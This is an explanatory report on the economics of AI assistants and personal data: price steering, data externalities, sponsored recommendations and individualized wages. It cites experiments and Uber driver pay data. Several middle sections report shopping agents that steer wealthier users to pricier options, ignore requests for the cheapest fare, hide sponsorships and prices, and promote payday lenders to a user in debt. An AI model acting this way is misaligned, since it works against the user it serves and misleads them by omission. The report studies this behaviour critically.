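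The remaining steps already happen with other kinds of data. Earlier research cited by Koi found that BiScience tied browsing records to lasting device identifiers, which can make it possible to tell whose records they are. Hedges explains that companies turn such records into "signals" about a person's future purchases, urgency and price sensitivity, and sell the signals to retailers and advertisers. A broker with somebody's chats could sell a shop a label such as "needs a new sofa this month", and the shop might never know that it came from a conversation.

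### Why a provider might keep the transcripts

OpenAI has commercial as well as ethical reasons to keep conversations from advertisers. A shop that bought a transcript could use it for later sales and perhaps resell it, whereas a shop that buys an ad has to pay again next time. OpenAI suggests that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5, and it can charge for many clicks from the same person without sharing that person's conversations.

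The value of the information also depends on how many rivals have it. In the earlier example of two shops on a street, 100 customers differ in which shop they prefer, and a company that knows their preferences could sell that data to one shop or both. As before, a shop without the data has to post its price first. The profits below don't subtract what the shops pay for the data.

| Who gets the data | Shop A's profit | Shop B's profit | Average price | Most the data could sell for |
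|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $500 | $500 | $10.00 | $0 |
| Both | $250 | $250 | $5.00 | $250 |
| Only B | $125 | $562.50 | $6.88 | $437.50 |

If both shops buy the data, each pays at most $125, because a shop earns $250 when both have the data and $125 when only its rival does. If the provider instead offers the data to B alone and threatens to sell it to A if B refuses, B would pay up to $437.50 to avoid being the shop without it. The provider therefore earns more by selling to only one shop, but customers pay more on average than if both had the data.

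This depends on B believing the threat. If B thought that neither shop would get the data after a refusal, it would pay only $62.50, and selling to both would be more profitable. The provider also has little reason to restrict how many companies it sells to when those companies don't compete. Someone's travel plans are just as valuable to a hotel if an airline also knows them.

An advertising auction limits access in a similar way. ChatGPT shows one ad at a time, so only the winning seller reaches the user at that moment. Rivals who might have offered a better price would have to wait for the user to look for them.

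### How far trust protects users

A provider that sold transcripts could also lose its users' trust, which OpenAI calls its "North Star" in advertising. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users when its ads reached the $1 billion annual rate, so the ads brought in less than a dollar per user per year. If a subscriber paying $20 a month left because of a scandal, OpenAI would lose about as much revenue as it gets from showing ads to 240 average users. People who stayed might become less frank, which would make the assistant less useful to them and the conversations less useful for choosing ads.

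This gives a large provider a strong reason to be careful, but only if users would find out. A tracking label that a hotel uses to raise its price would be much harder to notice than a leaked transcript. That reason is also weaker for companies that people hardly know they are dealing with. The makers of Urban VPN had no subscribers to lose, and many of their users presumably never read the privacy policy.

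Some well-known companies also sell customer data. Owens testified that the grocery chain Kroger collects data on 63 million customers and sells it to other companies. Kroger gets more than 35 per cent of its net income from the part of its business that includes its marketing arm. A retailer with an AI assistant could also sell what customers tell the assistant, although there is no public evidence that Kroger does this.

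### When other people's chats reveal yours

What people tell their AI assistants can affect even those who never use one. If people who ask about a certain kind of microphone usually pay extra for headphones, a seller can expect the same of anyone it knows is interested in that microphone. Economists call this a data externality, because one person's decision to share data affects people who had no part in it.

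A person's chat history becomes cheaper to buy once similar people have shared theirs. Suppose a company can charge someone $10 more if it has their chat history. If it has only a similar person's history, it can still guess well enough to charge them $8 more. Once the similar person has shared, refusing saves only $2, so an offer of slightly more than $2 is enough to buy the history.

With 1,000 such people, the company might have to pay the first one $10, but the other 999 would then accept about $2 each. It would pay roughly $2,000 for data that costs these people $10,000 in higher prices. They would all be better off if nobody shared, but one person's refusal wouldn't stop the others from sharing. People usually get a free or cheaper service instead of cash, but the same reasoning applies.

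*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) finds that people share too much when their data also reveals information about others, and that competition between platforms does not fix this and can make it worse. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2022) shows that a company trading in such data can keep nearly all of the data's value when there are enough people to learn from. Both results are theoretical, and their importance for chat histories depends on how well one person's conversations predict what another would pay.

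Customers in ZipRecruiter's second experiment could not have protected themselves by hiding how they reacted to prices, because the company had already learned from the first experiment how similar businesses responded. But it still needed their answers about their own businesses to know which price to charge.

Refusing to share should therefore protect facts about a customer's particular situation better than facts a seller can guess from other people's data. A seller can use that data to guess that someone with an expensive camera will pay more for a lens, but not to learn that this customer's camera broke this morning and that they are photographing a wedding tomorrow.

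## Can an assistant make people pay more without changing any price?

Even if everyone is offered the same prices, an assistant can raise what people spend by steering them, which means choosing which products to show them or in what order. Suppose a hotel charges all its guests $120 for a standard room and $200 for one with a sea view, and an assistant on its website picks which rooms to show. One guest would pay up to $150 for the standard room and up to $210 for the sea view. If the guest sees both, they take the standard room and keep a surplus of $30. If the assistant shows them only the sea view, they pay $80 more and their surplus falls to $10.

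The guest spends $80 more but loses only $20, because the sea view is worth $60 more to them. An individual price of $150 for the standard room would have taken their whole $30 gain. Steering can only push people towards products and prices that already exist, and it fails if the guest looks up the hotel's full list of rooms. But steering is harder to detect than individual prices. The Instacart volunteers found price differences by comparing what they paid for the same eggs, whereas every guest who saw the sea-view room would report the same $200.

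According to The American Prospect (2025), some of the pricing consultants in the FTC's 2024 study already offer sellers ranking tools that make people pay more without changing any price.

### Agents that recommend by wealth

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested whether shopping agents steer people without being told to. In about 325,000 runs, 13 models recommended flights, health insurance or computer science PhD programmes to 32 imaginary users. Each category had a fixed list of 200 options. The flights, all from Denver to Chicago, cost $91 to $883, and the insurance plans $85 to $1,350 a month.

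All 32 users were named Alex. They differed in their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, with two possibilities for each, and covered every combination. Sixteen were therefore rich and sixteen struggling, and the two groups were otherwise identical. Their requests gave no hint of how much money they had. In the main version of the test, the agent could look up any of the five facts about the user before recommending five options.

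The researchers measured the gap between the average price of the options recommended to the 16 rich users and the average for the 16 struggling ones. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to the rich users in every category with enough valid answers. Some models invented products, so the researchers left out those results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps for flights and insurance. The table shows the gaps for five of the models.

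| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Insurance, job hidden | Insurance, finances hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $317 | -$9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $246 | -$3 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $210 | -$1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $171 | -$14 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $77 | -$7 |

Hiding the user's finances almost eliminated the gap, and for flights it left all 13 models with gaps between -$11 and $17. Hiding the user's job instead widened the insurance gap for most models, including by 40 per cent for GPT-5.5. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the agents then relied more on the financial information still available. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since hiding the job reduced GPT-5-mini's gap from $124 to $105. A privacy setting that hides one sensitive fact may therefore offer little protection if another fact reveals the same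 thing.

Most of the gap between rich and struggling users came from recommending more expensive options to the rich. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal information recommended flights that were $85 more expensive for rich users and $51 cheaper for struggling ones. For insurance, the recommendations were $172 more expensive for rich users and $14 cheaper for struggling ones, though the true difference for struggling users could easily be zero.

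Agents could also work out a user's wealth from emails. In some runs, instead of a profile, they had an inbox of ten emails whose subject lines were the same for rich and struggling users. When the agents could read all ten, the flights gap was about a third as large on average as with the profile. When they could open only two, the gap for Opus 4.8 was $248, more than with the full profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose gap also grew, nearly always opened the two financial emails, so it read nothing else that might have weakened their effect.

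The version most like an assistant with a memory put the whole profile in the agent's instructions. The gap for flights then ranged from $12 to $249, depending on the model. Real chat histories would probably give weaker signals, because few people are as easy to classify as the users in these profiles. One of the emails to rich users mentioned $847,000 in capital gains, and the matching email to struggling users mentioned an income of $31,400. Priyanshu and colleagues did not test real users or long-term memory.

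A model that looks up a user's finances doesn't necessarily act on what it finds. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87 per cent of runs but recommended flights at nearly the same prices to both groups.

### When is a more expensive suggestion good service?

A travel agent who knows that a client is rich and hates changing planes might reasonably suggest a $300 direct flight instead of a $91 flight with two stops. The client may prefer it and be glad not to have to ask. Priyanshu and colleagues did not measure how much users would have liked the recommendations, so the gaps alone do not show that anyone was worse off.

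The insurance recommendations are harder to defend. For richer users, the agents tended to recommend plans with more cover and a lower deductible, which is the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts paying. Someone with large savings can most easily afford a high deductible, so wealth alone is a poor reason to recommend more cover. Richer users might still want a wider choice of doctors, but the agent would have to ask them whether they do.

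The test is clearest when users state a preference. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to struggling ones, a gap of $208. Because the list had five flights, even a perfect one would average more than the cheapest fare of $91, but it would be the same for both groups. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Opus 4.8 ($20).

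In one run, a user asked for the most affordable fare to Chicago. The agent found three emails about the user's finances and recommended a business-class ticket for $601, although the list included one for $91. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else, and usually did not say there was a cheaper option. A user who saw both tickets could easily have corrected the mistake.

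Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent may interpret "cheapest" as the cheapest option suitable for someone with the user's wealth. A price limit is harder to reinterpret, and when users asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent that obeys this limit can't produce a gap of more than $109, because the cheapest flight costs $91.

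### Adding a sponsor

No seller paid the agents in that experiment. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the company running an assistant earns commission on some products. The researchers told 23 models to act as a flight-booking assistant and suggested, but did not require, that they favour certain airlines. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and one that cost slightly more than half as much. The flights were otherwise alike, so a user who took the sponsored one would lose the whole difference in price.

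Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of runs, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 per cent. The average was 64 per cent for users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49 per cent for disadvantaged users. Reasoning before answering raised the rate for privileged users by about 17 percentage points but made no clear difference overall for disadvantaged users.

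In a second test, the user asked to book with a particular airline, which was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a more expensive sponsored flight in about 88 per cent of runs, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in every run. The models did not lie about either flight, but when they mentioned the sponsored one, they omitted the sponsorship about 65 per cent of the time on average and the price about 21 per cent of the time.

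A company could tell its assistant to put the customer first, but this does not always work. When Wu and colleagues instructed the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often chose it more than 90 per cent of the time.

These experiments built the sponsor's interest into the recommendation itself, whereas ads in ChatGPT appear below the answer. A provider also has reasons not to let sponsors influence its answers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical model of assistants that sell both ads and subscriptions, points out that a sponsored comparison may favour a product that suits the user less well, and that users who suspect commercial influence can come to trust the answer less. But a more capable assistant better understands what the user needs, which makes its ads more valuable.

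Users can sometimes avoid sponsored recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on ten open models and two from OpenAI. With that request, the share of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent for the open models and from 53 per cent to zero for OpenAI's.

A table helps less when every option available to the assistant is bad. In another test, a user described serious money problems to an assistant sponsored by payday lenders. Both OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 100 of their runs, and the open models did so 96 per cent of the time. A firm could profit from a conversation about debt by suggesting a very expensive loan, without changing any interest rate.

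### What larger baskets at Walmart show

Walmart had earlier said that users of Sparky, its AI shopping agent, spent about 35 per cent more, and in November 2026 it reported that their baskets were 40 per cent larger (Best, 2026, *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals*). Chief executive John Furner told analysts that customers who use Sparky find more of what they want, and that its use in the United States had more than doubled in a year (格隆汇, 2026, *沃尔玛：AI购物智能体正推动购物篮规模扩大*).

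If people with more to buy are more likely to ask for help, that alone could produce a difference of 40 per cent. Suppose Walmart gets 300 large orders of $120 each and 300 small ones of $40 each, and people use Sparky for 200 of the large orders and 100 of the small ones. Orders placed with Sparky then average $93.33, which is 40 per cent more than the $66.67 average for the others, even though every customer spent what they would have spent without Sparky.

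Statisticians call this self-selection. Comparing each customer's orders before and after they start using Sparky would help a little, but people may try it just when they have more to buy. Walmart could get a much better answer by offering Sparky to a random half of its customers and comparing the spending of everyone in each half, whether or not they used it.

Sparky can influence which version of a product people buy. *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts* (Rijo, 2026) describes a feature that fills a basket from a photo of a shopping list and picks the brand when the list doesn't name one. If someone writes only "coffee", Sparky could choose a cheap jar or an expensive one. There is no public evidence that it chooses according to what customers have said about their budgets.

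### Rankings that raise everyone's prices

Even a ranking that puts each shopper's favourite products first can make shoppers pay more, because it changes how much sellers gain by cutting prices. In *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in simulated markets where software set the prices and shoppers looked at products one at a time.

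Suppose two sellers, A and B, offer similar headphones that cost them nothing to make, and both charge $20. Of 100 shoppers, half would pay $10 more for A's pair than for B's, and the other half would pay $10 more for B's. Each shopper buys whichever pair the platform lists first.

Suppose the platform shows everyone the same list, with the best value for the average shopper at the top. If A cuts its price to $19, it goes to the top for all 100 shoppers, and its profit rises from $1,000 to $1,900. B then has to respond, and the two keep undercutting each other until the price is close to zero.

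Now suppose the platform ranks the headphones separately for each shopper. If A's seller cuts its price to $19, A still ranks second for everyone who prefers B. To win those shoppers, the seller would have to charge less than $10, and 100 sales at that price would earn less than the $1,000 it already makes. Neither seller has a reason to cut its price, so both keep charging $20.

Everyone gets their favourite headphones with the personal ranking. With the common list, half the shoppers get a pair worth $10 less to them but pay almost $20 less. The other half still get their favourite and save the same amount. Qiu and colleagues likewise find that a common ranking lowers prices and raises consumer welfare. The result held for several kinds of pricing software and with more sellers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI-Driven Personalized Pricing May Not Help Consumers*.

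In Thisse and Vives's model, by contrast, prices fell when sellers knew their customers in detail and could offer each one a different price. Here only the platform knows what people like, and each seller charges everyone the same price. An assistant that learned people's tastes from their chats and ranked products accordingly could therefore weaken price competition without sharing the chats with sellers.

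It is uncertain how much this matters in real markets. Foster School of Business' *When AI Algorithms Conspire* describes research that also suggests platforms can help sellers keep prices high, by recommending products in a way that maximises revenue and keeps expensive ones visible. But Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao used data from nearly 2,400 Amazon product searches and found that prices fall in categories where pricing software is common and shoppers consider few options, as reported in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*. Their study did not test personal rankings, but it is a reason not to assume that results from simulations carry over to real shops.

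### An agent that shops around

An agent that works only for the buyer could save people a lot of money by making sellers easier to compare. Suppose many shops sell the same camera at prices spread evenly between $100 and $200, and checking each shop takes $8 worth of a shopper's time. If a shopper has a quote of *p* dollars, another quote will save them (*p* − 100)²/200 dollars on average. At $140 this saving equals the $8 worth of time, so they should keep looking until they find a price of $140 or less. On average, they will pay $120 and spend $20 worth of time checking shops.

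If an agent reduces the cost of each check to 50 cents, it is worth checking shops until one charges $110 or less. The average price paid falls to $105, the checks cost $5, and the shopper saves $30 in total. Shops that charge more than $110 would lose these customers, so they might have to cut their prices too.

Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, using a model where buyers' searches and feedback also help later buyers. Making search easier, without changing how closely buyers inspect each product, leaves them better off in the long run. Giving buyers more information at each step can leave them worse off if the market's only feedback is totals, such as how many people looked at a product and bought it.

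An agent can also compare prices without identifying the buyer, although *When Agents Shop for You* suggests that the agent's questions may still hint at the buyer's budget.

In experiments by Amit Zac and Michal Gal, people who shopped with AI chatbots ended up with established brands at higher prices, without clearly better quality, according to ProMarket. A shopper who trusts the chatbot's first suggestion may therefore compare less than before, even though chatbots make comparing easier.

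An agent's sensitivity to price also depends on the model it uses. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between hotels in 3,600 tasks based on 179 real hotels in New York. When the options were a three-star hotel for $148 and a four-star hotel with slightly better reviews for $281, GPT-5.4 chose the cheaper one and Phi-4 Mini chose the more expensive one. Across the same set of two-hotel choices, GPT-5.4 spent an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini spent $393, a difference that did not depend on personal data.

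Five small open models picked whichever hotel was listed first between 88 and 100 per cent of the time, even when Kireyev swapped the order. A booking site could get such an agent to book almost any hotel by listing it first.

Kireyev estimated from the other models' choices how much extra each would pay for one more point on a ten-point review score, starting from a room that cost $250. The 20 reliable estimates ranged from $68 to $1,071, with a median of $269. Studies of human guests mostly put the value of a point between zero and about $60. The comparison is rough because those studies used different methods and Kireyev did not give people the same tasks.

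The dollar amounts also change a lot with the instructions. When Phi-4 Mini had to reason before answering, its estimate fell from $1,020 to $147. Adding a mild description of the client raised the amount for all six models that Kireyev tested this way, in one case from $70 to $215. An agent with access to months of a user's conversations may therefore spend more freely than one with no information about the user, even if no company has told it to.

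## How does knowing a worker's situation let an employer pay less?

An employer that pays everyone in a job the same wage has to set it high enough to attract the most reluctant person it wants to hire. People who would have worked for less benefit from this. If the employer knew who they were, it could pay them less without losing them.

An employer needs monopsony power, the buyer's counterpart of a seller's market power, to use a worker's situation to pay less. Kline (2025) argues in *Labor Market Monopsony* that the idea applies to any firm that has to raise pay to grow, not just to the only factory in a town. Workers may accept lower pay because they live nearby, like the job, or don't know what other firms would offer.

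### One wage for everyone

Suppose five people would each produce $30 worth of output an hour for a firm. Their reservation wages, the lowest they would accept, are $12, $16, $20, $24 and $28.

| Hourly wage for all | Workers hired | Profit | Workers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 1 | $18 | $0 |
| $16 | 2 | $28 | $4 |
| $20 | 3 | $30 | $12 |
| $24 | 4 | $24 | $24 |
| $28 | 5 | $10 | $40 |

The most profitable wage is $20 an hour. To go from two workers to three, the firm pays the new worker $20 and gives the other two a raise of $4 each. That costs $28 and brings in $30. A fourth worker would cost $24 plus $4 raises for the other three, or $36, so the firm stops at three. It turns away someone who asks for only $24 and would produce $30. Azar and Marinescu (2024) point out in *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* that this happens because the firm has to pay everyone the same.

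The same comparison leads to the standard formula for a monopsony wage. Let *p* be the value of what one more worker produces and *w* the wage. Let *e* be the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, which is the percentage by which its workforce grows when it raises pay by 1 per cent. A 1 per cent raise costs the firm 1 per cent of *w* for each worker it already has. It also attracts *e* per cent more workers, and each of them adds *p* − *w* to profit. At the most profitable wage, the cost and the gain are equal:

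*w* = *e* × (*p* − *w*), which gives *w* = *p* × *e* / (1 + *e*)

If *e* is 4, workers get 80 per cent of the value of their output. If nearly everyone would leave over a small pay cut, *e* is very large and the wage is close to *p*.

### How much power employers have

Most estimates of *e* for individual firms are between 2 and 6, according to Azar and Marinescu. The table shows some of the estimates they review and the wage the formula gives for a worker who produces $30 an hour.

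| Workers | Elasticity | Wage for $30 of output |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 0.1 | $2.73 |
| Uber drivers in the US | 2 | $20.00 |
| Manufacturing workers in Colombia | 2.5 | $21.43 |
| Workers in Oregon | 4.2 | $24.23 |
| US academics on the tenure track | 5.1 | $25.08 |
| US academics off the tenure track | 28.6 | $28.99 |

The lowest estimate is for Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) measured how quickly workers took up more than 600,000 batches of tasks at different rates of pay, and reanalysed five experiments that had set pay at random. Both methods suggest that 10 per cent more pay attracts only about 1 per cent more workers. This is surprising for a site that lists its tasks in one place, but people may prefer particular tasks or find it hard to tell which ones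 are worth doing. The $2.73 is the wage that would be most profitable for the employer, not an estimate of what workers actually earn, and many people who post tasks have probably never tried to calculate it.

Estimates also depend heavily on the method. *Monopsony in Labor Markets* (Sokolova and Sorensen, 2021) collected 1,320 estimates from 53 studies. Some studies measure how employment responds to wages, and their median elasticity is 1.4, according to a summary in *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (Fernández Salguero, 2025). Others measure how wages respond to employment and invert the result, which gives a median of about 14. Under the formula, wages would be 58 per cent of output at the first median and 93 per cent at the second. Sokolova and Sorensen suggest that labour market institutions, such as unions and minimum wages, stop employers from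 using much of their power. If so, personal data would be most useful to employers where those institutions are weak.

### When the employer knows each person's limit

If the firm in the example knows all five workers' reservation wages and pays each worker exactly that, it hires all five. Its profit rises from $30 to $50 an hour, and the workers' surplus falls from $12 to zero. The $12 and $16 workers used to earn $20, so they lose $8 and $4 an hour. The $24 and $28 workers now have jobs but are no better off than without them.

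Of the extra $20 in profit, $12 comes from paying existing workers less and $8 from hiring more people. Kline divides the gain into these two parts for any set of reservation wages. Average pay is still $20 an hour, because the new workers earn more than that and two of the old ones earn less. In Kline's model, the average also stays the same whenever the elasticity is constant. A firm's average pay could therefore look normal while the people with the fewest alternatives earned much less than before.

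As with prices, partial information can have different effects depending on what it reveals. Suppose the $24 and $28 workers have offers from rival firms, and the $12 and $16 workers are behind on their rent.

| What the firm knows | Wages offered | Workers hired | Profit | Workers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $20 | 3 | $30 | $12 |
| Who has a rival offer | $24 to them, $20 to others | 4 | $36 | $12 |
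| Who is behind on rent | $16 to them, $24 to others | 4 | $40 | $8 |
| Every reservation wage | $12 to $28 | 5 | $50 | $0 |

Learning about the rival offers lets the firm hire the $24 worker without giving everybody else a raise, and nobody loses. Learning about the rent lets it cut the pay of the two workers who are behind on rent from $20 to $16. The $20 worker gets a raise to $24, because the firm no longer has to give the other two the same raise. Workers as a group lose $4 an hour, and the two whose pay is cut are the ones who need the money most.

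### Bargaining

Many employers negotiate pay instead of making one fixed offer. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2025), in *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*, surveyed 772 German firms and nearly 10,000 workers. They found that 78 per cent of the firms' workers had jobs in which the firm might pay equally qualified people differently. A typical firm had modest room to raise pay, by 3 per cent for people entering the labour market, 7 per cent for experienced staff and 13 per cent for managers.

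A negotiated wage depends on the worker's outside option. Suppose a firm and a worker who produces $30 an hour split the gain from a deal equally. If the worker could earn $20 elsewhere, the gain is $10 and the wage is $25. If that other job falls through and the next best pays $12, the gain is $18 and the wage is $21. The worker still gets part of the gain by bargaining, but earns $4 an hour less. If the firm doesn't know the other job is gone, the worker can negotiate as before and may still get $25.

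Delay also costs some people more than others. Suppose a job ends on a fixed date and offers 2,000 hours of work if it starts today. A worker with no other income is sure they could get $25 an hour by holding out for two weeks. They would miss 80 hours of work and earn $48,000, the same as if they accepted $24 an hour now. If they would also lose their flat by waiting, at a cost of $4,000, they would be left with $44,000, the same as if they accepted $22 now. An employer that knew about the flat could offer $22. The employer also loses output while the job is vacant, but the worker usually can't tell how badly it needs someone.

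In most negotiations, neither side knows the other's limit. Kline describes a model in which workers ask for more than the least they would take, and firms offer less than the most they would pay. Sometimes this prevents a deal that would have helped both. For example, a worker who would accept $24 might insist on $27, while a firm that could pay $30 refuses to go above $26. An employer that knew the worker's limit could avoid this failure, but it could also pay the worker just over $24.

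Employers already try to find out what people would accept. Almost all the German firms ask applicants for their salary expectations, and about a third insist on an answer. They use the answers to set pay, and 44 per cent said differences in first offers matter at least as much as the haggling afterwards. But applicants know the employer will see the figure, so they can aim high. Someone who asks an AI assistant whether they could get by on $35,000 a year has no reason to inflate the figure.

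A rival offer is a worker's strongest bargaining tool. In Azar and Marinescu's model, firms can match each other's offers. Two identical firms competing for the same employee bid the wage up to the full value of the work, whereas an unemployed person with one offer gets only the minimum they would accept. The German survey also found that workers with better outside options were more likely than colleagues in the same occupation to ask for higher pay and get it. A worker's chat about how to answer a rival offer could show an employer whether the offer is real or a bluff, and how much it is for.

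### Which facts in a chat history matter

A résumé mostly describes what a person can do. Job seekers leave out their debts and failed applications, but they may well discuss both with an AI assistant. The table shows how, in theory, such facts would affect a pay offer.

| What the person mentions | What it bears on | Likely effect on the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Debts or overdue rent | Reservation wage, because waiting is costly | Lower |
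| A lease that is about to end | Reservation wage | Lower if they need an income to rent a new home, higher if the job would tie them to an expensive area |
| Rejections from other employers | Outside option, perhaps productivity | Lower |
| A rival offer | Outside option, perhaps productivity | Higher |
| Fear of dismissal | Outside option, perhaps productivity | Lower |
| Trouble with a basic part of the job | Productivity | Lower |

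An employer could easily misread some of these facts. Debt may make someone desperate for any job, but a person who has to repay $2,000 a month may be unable to take one that pays too little. A worker who fears dismissal can't rely on their present job as a fallback, so a new employer could offer them less. Their present employer could also use that fear to refuse a raise, and would know whether it was justified.

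Knowing a worker's preferences, as well as their hardships, can let an employer pay less. A person who tells an assistant that they love a company's products, or want to work near their child's school, may accept less pay from that company, or from an employer near the school, than from others. Knowing preferences can also help an employer make offers that people want to accept. *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (2025) finds that, in a simulated ride-hailing service, accounting for drivers' preferences improved the platform's performance by 8 per cent when drivers cared little about location and 20 per cent when they cared a lot.

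Paying workers by productivity is different from paying them by need. If one worker produces $36 an hour and another $30, wages of $24 and $20 give each of them two thirds of what they produce. By the labour version of Stigler's definition of price discrimination, the firm treats them alike. If the firm pays a third worker $16 because their rent is overdue, though they also produce $30 an hour, it is discriminating on need.

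A worker's likely productivity and outside options are harder to separate when one fact bears on both. An applicant whom ten firms have rejected has fewer alternatives, but those firms may also have noticed a weakness. Kline thinks skilled workers probably have better outside options in general. An employer could therefore claim that it pays rejected applicants less because they will do worse work. It could test this by checking whether the people it has already hired produced less if they had more rejections. If rejections and output are unrelated, a lower offer only takes advantage of the applicant's lack of alternatives.

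### What holds employers back

Employers don't always use information about what workers want, even when they could. *Bidding for Talent* (Roussille and Scuderi, 2026) studied Hired.com, an American website where technology firms send salary offers to candidates. The average candidate was a software engineer in San Francisco who expected $139,000 a year. Candidates differed in how much they liked the same firm, and the typical difference was worth 14 per cent of the salary they asked for. These differences were partly predictable, so a firm could have offered less to the people most likely to want to work there. But a model in which firms ignored the differences fitted the offers better than one in which firms used them. If firms had used them, the keenest candidates would have lost another 3 percentage points of the value of their work, or roughly $5,000 a year, compared with the least keen.

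One reason for employers to limit individualized wages is that coworkers compare their pay. Kline cites evidence that paying people differently for similar work can harm morale and productivity. In the five-worker example, individual wages raise profit by $20 an hour. If the four lower-paid workers learned that the fifth earned $28 and each produced $5 less an hour as a result, that gain would disappear.

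Employers that pay people the least they will accept may also find it hard to keep them. If a worker who would accept $12 earns $20, a rival has to offer more than $20 to hire them away, assuming the jobs are otherwise equally attractive. If the worker earns $12, a rival can offer $12.50, and the employer then has to match it or pay to recruit and train someone else. A firm that expects this has a reason to pay more than the least a worker will accept, even if it knows exactly what that amount is.

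Competition protects workers only if other employers make them offers. If two firms both know that someone produces $30 an hour and is behind on rent, neither can hire them for $16 as long as the other would gain by offering $17. But a person who has applied to only one firm, or can reach only one by bus, doesn't have this protection.

Pay scales and union agreements can limit individual wages directly. In the survey, 41 per cent of the German firms had employees under a collective agreement. These agreements mostly set minimum pay and let firms pay individuals more, so they don't rule out individual wages. A minimum can still make a large difference. If the firm in the five-worker example knew every reservation wage but had to pay at least $20, it would pay three people $20 and the others $24 and $28. It would hire all five, nobody would earn less than under the single wage, and profit would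 still rise from $30 to $38.

Kline quotes David Weil's argument that large firms rarely pay people in similar jobs differently, even though it could be profitable. Weil argues that these firms outsource work partly to avoid unequal pay among their own staff. Outsourced workers may have no union or pay scale and may never meet the people they would want to compare pay with. The same is true of many people who get their work through an app, and the app's software can make each of them a separate offer.

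## What does the evidence show about individualized pay?

Apps sometimes offer two people different pay for the same work at the same time. Uber drivers have filmed this, and researchers who interviewed nurses report that it also happens on staffing apps. But nobody outside the companies has shown why the offers differ, or whether they depend on what a company knows about a worker's needs or alternatives. The most detailed evidence comes from Uber drivers in the UK, who used data protection law to get copies of their records.

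### Uber drivers' pay before and after 2023

Binns, Stein and colleagues analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024 in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025). The drivers requested their data through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, and helped choose what the researchers measured.

For years, Uber calculated UK fares from the length and duration of a trip and kept a fixed share, at first 20 per cent and later 25 per cent. In February 2023, it introduced what it calls dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended it to the rest of the country. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, depending on the place, the time, the chance that someone cancels and other factors that Uber has not disclosed. If any of the undisclosed factors are personal, the pay is partly individualized.

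The table shows average hourly pay in the year before the change and the year after it. All figures are before subtracting drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

| Hourly pay | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| All time available for work, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Only time driving to or carrying passengers, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| All time available, 114 drivers who worked in both years | £18.52 | £17.07 |

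The first row uses the definition of working time that the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, which includes waiting for a job with the app on. Uber prefers the definition in the second row and pays drivers only for that time.

The two rows show that roughly four fifths of the fall in hourly pay came from longer waits, and a fifth from lower pay while on a job. Drivers were on a job for about 60 per cent of their available time before the change (22.20 divided by 37.01) and 53 per cent after it. If that share had stayed at 60 per cent, hourly pay would have fallen by about 66 pence instead of £3.14. Binns and colleagues also found that in most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers.

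Waits can get longer without individualized pay. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited too many new people, and one pointed out that having them all on the road at once costs the company nothing. If over-recruitment is the cause, pay per hour would have fallen even under the old formula.

### Uber's share of the fare

Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 per cent after the change, but its median share rose to 29 per cent. On some trips Uber kept more than half, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share tended to be highest on expensive trips, where drivers also earned less per minute.

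Taking a larger percentage of expensive fares lets a company keep more money without raising its average share per trip. If a driver makes one trip for £10 and another for £40, a flat 25 per cent gives Uber £12.50. If Uber instead takes 10 per cent of the cheap fare and 40 per cent of the expensive one, its average share per trip is still 25 per cent, but it keeps £17.

Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. They left out the year in between because the fare data Uber supplied for it did not show what passengers had paid. They do not mention adjusting these amounts for inflation, which was high in those years, so the real increase was probably smaller.

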